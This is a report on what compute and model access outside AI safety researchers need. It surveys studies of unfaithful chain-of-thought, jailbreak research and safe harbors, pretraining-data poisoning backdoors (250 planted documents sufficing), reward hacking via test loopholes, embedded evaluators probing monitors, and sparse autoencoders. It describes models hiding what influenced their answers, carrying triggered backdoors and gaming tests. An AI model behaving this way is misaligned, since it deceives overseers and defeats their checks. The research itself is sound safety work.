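To test a model's written reasoning, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that favors a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and others, 2023) is the best-known demonstration. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), such hints significantly shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

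Later tests found the same problem in reasoning models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote that it didn't see any hints, although a hint had demonstrably affected its answer. The paper itself reports that models systematically underreport what influenced them.

Researchers disagree about what these omissions mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false, and the standard test can't always distinguish the two. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a failure. It is less convincing when the model denies having seen the hint, because then the explanation is false.

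The test costs little. If a team asks 1,000 questions with and without a hint and each response is 1,000 tokens long, the output costs $100 on Astra. But the team needs to see the actual reasoning, as OpenAI's own researchers could with o3-mini, and developers don't always show it to outsiders. If a developer provides only a summary and it doesn't mention the hint, outsiders can't tell whether the reasoning did.

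### Retired models and closed services

Researchers who rely on a paid interface can't keep a copy of the model they studied. OpenAI will shut down o3 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. Outsiders will have had 16 months to study that version of GPT-5 and check each other's results. Fine-tuned versions disappear with the model they came from, including the misaligned copies of GPT-4o.

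OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but it gave three for GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Everyone else will have to repeat the experiments on a different model, and if the results differ, they won't know whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Anyone who downloaded Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2023 can still run the same model.

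Access to fine-tuning is shrinking too. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. Since July it has also turned away organizations that haven't recently used a fine-tuned model, and in January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs altogether. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning. The software vendor Tessl (2026) reports that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms, but it doesn't specify which versions.

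A university group therefore can't start this kind of work on OpenAI's models through the public service, even though each job might cost only a few dollars. It can work on open models, but then it learns nothing directly about the models most people use.

### Usage rules and safe harbors

A developer's terms of service may also forbid the research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards, even for research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or justification after the artist found that its image generator plagiarized existing pictures.

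The paper reports that this uncertainty leads some researchers to choose less sensitive topics or share their findings only with close contacts. It also reports that many work on Llama models, partly because they can attack a downloaded model without risking an account.

This evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out people who were deterred entirely, so the true effect could be larger. But Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and prohibited work went ahead, including the transferred jailbreaks of 2023. The terms probably discouraged some research without preventing it.

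"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, for example by reporting flaws promptly and protecting users' data. American companies might otherwise sue under laws against unauthorized computer access or against circumventing copy protection. Under a technical safe harbor, the company promises not to penalize the accounts of researchers who follow the rules, and offers an appeal if it suspends an account by mistake. Universities or other trusted organizations could decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't favor researchers they like.

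Malicious users would gain little from these commitments, since they would have to follow the disclosure rules to be protected. However, a company can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. A safe harbor is also weak if the company alone judges whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed in 2024. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left its scope somewhat unclear.

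Some companies also run researcher-access programs, which give selected applicants free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues welcome the credits but report a strong impression that it helps to know people at OpenAI. Applicants without connections might never hear back. Established groups can make their own arrangements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, doesn't accept payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research*.

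### How much access an audit needs

An unlimited account with full legal protection would still return only text. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What outsiders get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | answers to their prompts | run test questions, try handwritten or transferred jailbreaks |
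| Gray-box | some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | guide an attack by those probabilities |
| White-box | weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | run gradient searches, train probes, look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | training data, code, documents and internal test results | trace a problem to a decision made in development |

One argument against relying on black-box access is that auditors can't try every possible input. They have to guess which prompts will reveal a problem, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, an auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

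Professional evaluators have similar doubts about their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure we can infer much about other settings from test results.

The search for jailbreak suffixes supports the argument for white-box access because it requires gradients. A model that withstands this search has passed a harder test than one that withstands handwritten prompts. White-box access lets auditors use more methods, but some don't yet work reliably. The Apollo-style probe, for example, failed on models trained to lie.

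*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries show how a system behaves in practice, the same tests work on any model, and developers take on less risk than they would by revealing more. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access.

How much access outside researchers need seems to depend on what they study. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published papers to learn what access each field used. Sampling answers was enough for many tests of what models can do, but research on how models work internally often required reading and changing their activations. Researchers had also dropped some projects for lack of access, including work on behavior that only the most capable models show, and a list of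 published results can't include those projects.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer a special research interface to people they trust. Among other things, it would provide:

- token probabilities
- fine-tuning
- versions of a model that stay available after newer ones come out
- basic facts about a model's size and training data
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

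A less restrictive interface could let researchers run any computation on a model without being able to copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it would be enough for probes and gradient searches. OpenAI's public service has become more restrictive since 2023, at least on fine-tuning.

### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A criminal could have used the same service as the $0.20 experiment to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards for the same price. Even authorized tests can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity evaluation. In some of these evaluations, testers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

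Companies also want to protect trade secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak its model architecture, and it treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive.

Casper and colleagues respond that audits can use restricted interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements like those in other industries. These measures would address much of the security objection for a small number of professional auditors. They are less practical for a graduate student who wants to try an idea for a week.

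Confidentiality can also protect the auditor. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which the developer can't see the evaluator's prompts, so it can't prepare the model for them. The secure computation for one of these tests, a confidential biosecurity benchmark, took just over a minute.

There is no agreed standard for outside access to models. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from a British security think tank, calls current arrangements fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. Government evaluators face the same problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but could not verify that OpenAI's fix worked in the final version. The institute had the necessary experts, and more computing power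 would not have helped.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further in giving outsiders access. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was removed.

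Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze the internals of its models.

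The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these projects worthwhile but well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak to only some of its staff. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. Judging by the published terms, this criticism seems right, although OpenAI could still widen access after the pilots.

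The evaluators' independence is also in question. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

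Embedded evaluators don't need much compute of their own. OpenAI, for example, is supplying Apollo and Transluce with the compute for their tests. Small teams with access can also find a lot. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so a university group can't get this kind of access just by raising money.

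## Safety questions that need training from scratch or very large models

Nearly all the experiments described so far start from a model that a developer has already trained. Some questions can't be answered this way. To find out how pretraining data affects safety, researchers have to pretrain models themselves. Other problems may appear only in very large models, or after kinds of training that companies keep private. And some methods for examining a finished model involve training that takes as much compute as pretraining a small model. More compute would remove only some of these obstacles.

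### Poisoned pretraining data

Developers pretrain models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If the attack's success depends on that share, larger models are harder to attack this way, because they train on more text and the attacker has to plant more documents.

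Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

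Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would take about 155,000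 documents of the same length.

By the 6ND formula, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes 2.0e22 FLOP, or about 45,000 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed. That would cost $88,000 at the list price, and the study needed nine such runs. Training all 72 models would take about 2.5e23 FLOP, or 560,000 A100-hours, and cost about $1.1 million, which is 56 times the upper limit of the middle cost band.

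Souly and colleagues also studied the question with less compute. They took Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate versions and everything needed to resume training, and continued training it from the halfway point on poisoned data. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Pythia's batches hold about 2 million tokens, so a run of 300 batches takes roughly 60 A100-hours. The number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

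The same was true when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

A university group could therefore have found the main pattern for a few hundred dollars. The result is worrying for frontier models because the pattern holds when model size and pretraining data grow together, which such a group could not have shown. Even the 13-billion-parameter runs used only about a thousandth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model is still an extrapolation.

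The study counts as mixed. Javier Rando, affiliated with both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the pretraining experiments with advice from two other Anthropic researchers. The acknowledgments list a publicly funded British cluster for the Pythia experiments, but not the machines used to train the 72 models. Nothing in the design required private weights or data, so most outside groups would have lacked the compute and the people who know how to run large training jobs.

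Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then trained on clean data to work as agents. The backdoors survived, and the attack succeeded more often in the larger models. The authorship was again mixed, with four lead authors who were university or industry researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program and four others who worked at Anthropic.

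### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also change pretraining data to make a model safer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology stays ignorant of the subject even after an attacker fine-tunes the model. Such resistance matters most for open-weights models, because their developers can't monitor users or recall downloaded copies. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

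The researchers filtered the data in two stages. First, a program flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. A small language model then decided which of the flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. They then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different degrees of filtering.

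To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the team used public questions about related but harmless biology. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36% without filtering to 24% with the strictest filter, which is about the level of guessing. Average scores on four general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The filtered models also held up well against fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards for open models typically failed within several hundred training steps, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, although they did learn some of the material. Circuit breakers, the defense that reroutes a model's internal representations, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text.

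An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. Each attack took 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than compute, since the biology dataset they used was part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible for a lone attacker but less so for a well-funded one. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped with this, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the relevant passage along with each question.

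This study's compute use and budget are unusually well documented. One training run took 3.14e22 FLOP, or 15,632 H100-hours, which is about five days on 128 H100s. That FLOP count is 39% higher than the standard estimate of 6ND (six times parameters times training tokens), mainly because the program recomputed some activations to save memory. The team did all its pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract, which would pay for about eight such runs at the H100 list price.

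A FLOP count can badly understate how much GPU time a group has to rent. Filtering added less than 1% to the FLOP of a training run, but it took a day and a half on 80 H100s. Those 2,880 GPU-hours were 18% of the time for a training run.

O'Brien and colleagues used public data, public training software and a model design that EleutherAI had already published. Other outside groups could have run the experiment if they had half a million dollars for compute and the staff to use it. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full biology test, partly for financial reasons, so its models were weaker than other open models of the same size.

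A larger budget would also help show whether filtering training data becomes more or less effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, and this became more effective as models grew. For the largest models, it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

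### Pretraining on stories about AI

Pretraining data contains many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers on deception to science fiction about machines that turn on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn to behave like the systems described there. Geodesic Research led the study, with co-authors at Cambridge, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The team compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and avoided most of the training for one version by starting from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had released.

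On questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced this rate to 31%. Adding fictional documents about AI systems that behave well reduced it to 9%, although these documents were about 1% of the data. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%.

The good documents described situations similar to those in the questions, which could have made the test too easy. But on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, misaligned choices still fell from 40% to 6%. The bad documents had no effect on that set, so there is weaker evidence that stories about evil AI make models worse. All the questions were multiple choice, and a model that picks the right option may not act that way in a long task.

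The benefit persisted after later training. Both models went through the same instruction and preference training and were given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the good documents then chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

| Pretraining experiment | Model and data | Processor time | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
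| Hu and colleagues, one run of the largest model | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 5,400 A100-hours (estimate) | $10,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, one run | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 15,632 H100-hours | $61,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, one run | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | about 20,000 H100-hours | $78,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, one run of the largest model | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 45,000 A100-hours (estimate) | $88,000 |
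| Souly and colleagues, all 72 models | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 560,000 A100-hours (estimate) | $1.1 million |

Follow-up work may be much cheaper. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. That part of a run takes roughly 2,000 H100-hours, or about $8,000, so other groups can now test new kinds of documents on a published model within the middle cost band. However, full runs were needed to establish that this shortcut works.

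### Reward hacking in production training

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model earns a reward when its program passes automatic tests. The model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its production training environments also showed misalignment in unrelated evaluations. This is more worrying than emergent misalignment from training on bad examples, because a developer could cause it by accident during ordinary training.

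Outsiders couldn't check the result directly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that they didn't have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training methods and environments. They rebuilt the experiment with four open models, two from Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion).

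The team gave the models programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. A model could, for example, end the program early with a code that signals success. Like Anthropic, they used two ways of making the models aware of the loopholes:

- In the prompted version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.
- In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 made-up articles, papers and blog posts that described the loopholes. The instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention them.

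The reward hacking was easy to reproduce. All four models learned it in the prompted version at most of the settings tried. In the document version, both Olmo models learned it but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The misalignment was much less consistent. In the document version, the Olmo models' average rate of misaligned answers across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The highest-scoring model gave misaligned answers 65% of the time on one test, Frame Colleague, which accounts for 10.8 of its 12.8 points. A control model that had the same training without the loopholes also drifted toward misalignment, which makes the increase for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo less certain.

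Another difference appeared before reinforcement learning started. Training on the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned, while Anthropic had reported no such effect. If training on documents about reward hacking is enough to cause some of the misalignment, the hacking itself can't have caused all of it.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from how the models reasoned. During reinforcement learning, developers often use a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. With a higher penalty, the models more often used a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The researchers think this might weaken the link between using loopholes and misalignment, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

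The two studies are also hard to compare because they used different graders. Anthropic's tests worked for Claude but sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misalignment, so the British team replaced the graders with a single, stricter one. This change could explain some of the gap.

The reproduction gives little support to the idea that model size explains the weaker effect. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the four models, showed almost no increase in misalignment in the prompted version, and its score fell significantly when the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompts. This isn't a clean test of size, because GPT-OSS 120B, unlike the Olmo models, had already been through OpenAI's later training. Size remains a possible explanation, especially since emergent misalignment from insecure code was most consistent in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

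For Olmo 32B, training on the documents and then on ordinary instructions used about 366 million tokens, which takes about 160 A100-hours and costs about $300. Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to write many attempts at each problem and the code from each attempt has to run in an isolated environment. The team rewrote parts of its training software to make this fast enough, and a university group without engineers to do that work would have found the project harder.

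With more compute, outsiders could train larger open models. But to learn which feature of Anthropic's training caused the stronger effect, they would need Claude's weights and the production environments, or an Anthropic team willing to run the comparison for them.

Outsiders can study the narrower question of whether a model that learns some hacks will use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an open collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After fine-tuning on some of these, Qwen models exploited loopholes they hadn't been trained on more often, but only when explicitly asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. Other groups can build on this work without a company's permission.

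### How a sparse autoencoder works

Linear probes take little compute to fit because researchers decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find features that nobody has named yet, take much more compute to train. OpenAI used one to search for the persona behind emergent misalignment.

The method tries to solve a specific problem. A single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated subjects, so researchers can't read the numbers one by one. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a proposed reason is that models store more features than they have numbers, by giving each feature a direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap. An autoencoder tries to recover these directions in the following steps:

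1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record its activations at one layer. The model itself doesn't change.
2. An encoder converts each list of activations h into a much longer list z. Each entry in z is the strength of one possible feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild h from z.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the rebuilt activations match the originals while most entries in z are zero.
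5. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by steering the model with that feature.

In a common version, the equations are

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions, each kept at length 1. The first part of the loss measures the error in rebuilding h. The second part penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

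Suppose the activations have two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or by using the third alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors using the third feature alone. If the model represents some concept in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder has found it without needing a label.

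### From small dictionaries to GPT-4

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in small language models, using orders of magnitude less compute than training those models. The researchers hoped the method would be a step toward a complete list of a model's features, which might one day make it possible to guarantee that the model would not deceive people.

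The cost of training an autoencoder on a model's activations grows with the number of features, the width of the model and the amount of text. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 activations per token, an autoencoder with 131,000 features has about 1.1 billion parameters. Training it on a billion tokens takes 14 A100-hours, and running the model to get the activations takes another 31, which together cost about $90.

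Each autoencoder covers one place in the model, so covering three places in each of 32 layers would take 96 autoencoders and about 1,400 A100-hours. Training on eight times as much text would raise the total to more than 11,000 A100-hours, or $22,000. Storage is also a problem. At 16 bits per number, the activations for a billion tokens fill 8 terabytes for each place, or nearly 800 terabytes for all 96. A team can avoid storing them all at once, but only by writing software that generates activations and trains on them at the same time.

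Frontier developers have worked at a much larger scale. Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, according to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). The following month, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, which made training easier to control.

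OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, so we can only guess the cost. If GPT-4 has 10,000 activations per token, the autoencoder has 320 billion parameters, and 6ND gives 7.7e22 FLOP. That is about 170,000 A100-hours, or $330,000, excluding the cost of running GPT-4. An efficient program can skip most of the work for inactive features, but the encoder's forward pass alone would still take about 29,000 A100-hours. Either figure puts the project in the high cost band, although both are less than 1% of the estimated compute for training GPT-4. An outside group with this budget couldn't have done the work, because it didn't have GPT-4's activations.

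### Published autoencoders and doubts about the method

For open models, a company can pay for the training once and share the results. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Google DeepMind's autoencoders for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. They wrote that the high cost of training a full set was limiting research outside industry. Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

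With a published set of autoencoders, researchers only need to run the model and look up the features, which takes about as much compute as using a probe. The Qatar group's work on refusal and the Bonn group's work on personas both relied on autoencoders that others had trained. But each autoencoder fits one layer of one model, so outsiders can reuse them only on models that somebody else chose. They would have to train new autoencoders for a new or heavily altered model.

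Researchers have also come to doubt what the features mean. Because people can't inspect millions of features by hand, they use language models to describe the features and score the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that these scores don't distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. If so, a good score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Another 2025 paper reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of finding a single complete list of features.

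The method is still useful despite these problems. *Position* (2025) argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. Researchers in the persona studies used them this way and also tested the features by steering. When researchers already know what they want to detect and have labeled examples, they can start with a linear probe, which takes less compute. The doubts about autoencoders also weaken the case for paying outside groups to train their own large dictionaries, at least until there is a better way to judge a dictionary's quality.

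## What researchers say limits them, and what donated compute produced

The cost of a finished study doesn't show which experiments the researchers gave up. Three surveys have asked AI researchers about the resources they lack. None sampled safety researchers alone, and the newest dates from April 2024, so they show what limited AI research in general a few years ago. Safety researchers may differ, especially in how much they depend on access to models that companies keep private.

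### People, data and compute

The largest survey came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published the results in a policy brief, followed by a peer-reviewed paper, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The team listed about 27,000 researchers at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added about 3,900 people in AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, most of them in June 2022. If everyone on the list got an invitation, fewer than 2% replied. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

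In one question, respondents rated what had mattered for the success of their most significant project of the past five years. 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". This wording favors talent, because every project needs skilled people but only some need large amounts of compute, and a project that needs a moderate amount can still suffer without it.

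A question about money is more informative because it is close to a direct question about the bottleneck. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would spend the money on data. However, 82% of the academics used processors that their institution already owned, so some may not have chosen compute because they didn't expect to pay for it.

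Respondents also reported how often they had changed their plans over the past two years. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They had revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. About 76% had revised projects at least "sometimes" for lack of compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

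Compute shortages therefore seem to shrink projects more often than they stop them. In safety research, for example, FAR.AI left the largest models in one family out of its study of adversarial training, citing compute constraints, and Meade and colleagues ended every jailbreak search after 24 hours. Both studies were published as successes, although more compute would have improved them.

### The worries of heavy users

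Respondents whose most demanding project had taken more GPU-hours worried more that a lack of compute would limit their future work, and academics with very high use worried most. Heavy users had also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute.

Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose fields according to how much compute they want to use. One respondent would have liked more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. A light user who reports no shortage may have all the compute they need, or may have stopped considering ideas that require more. We can't tell which from the survey, since nobody counts a project as rejected if they dropped the idea before planning it.

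In CSET's survey, academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, although the academics had spent less money. Their resources may still have been unequal, because the survey didn't establish what kinds of GPU they used, and a desktop card does much less in an hour than a data-center processor. The industry sample also covered companies of all sizes, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But CSET reports in its summary that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, and it warns against treating compute as an all-purpose way to promote AI progress.

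Most respondents answered five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, but only 40% expected it to do so in the next decade. Frontier developers have since invested heavily in compute. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute grows about fivefold a year, which suggests that the respondents' needs have changed too.

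### Who has the processors

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), published the previous year, found that hardware was very unequally distributed. It surveyed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language processing. The survey was open for 17 days in July 2021 and drew 312 responses, the largest group from students.

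Of these respondents, 229 estimated how many GPUs or equivalent processors were available to them, for a total of about 11,200. Together, 87.8% of these 229 had 9.7% of the total, an average of between five and six processors each. Fifteen had access to more than 100 processors each, and together they accounted for 85.6% of the total.

These shares may exaggerate the inequality. The survey asked heads of research groups for the average number of GPUs available to each researcher, but asked everyone else how many were "available to you". Someone with an account on a shared cluster might have counted all of its GPUs, even if hundreds of other people used them. The largest answer was 3,000. The finding that 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a few very large answers.

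Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than other groups, but the differences between pairs of groups were not statistically significant, and GPU numbers varied widely within each group, so the inequality was not simply between universities and companies. Researchers at small companies had some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, which suggests that whether someone is short of compute depends on what they are trying to do.

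Lee and colleagues also asked respondents whether a shortage of compute had kept them from running an important experiment in the past year, and 57.4% said yes while 36.2% said no. These results are compatible with CSET's, though they look worse, because the question covered only compute. A respondent could answer yes and still have lost more time to a shortage of people or data.

### What academics can train

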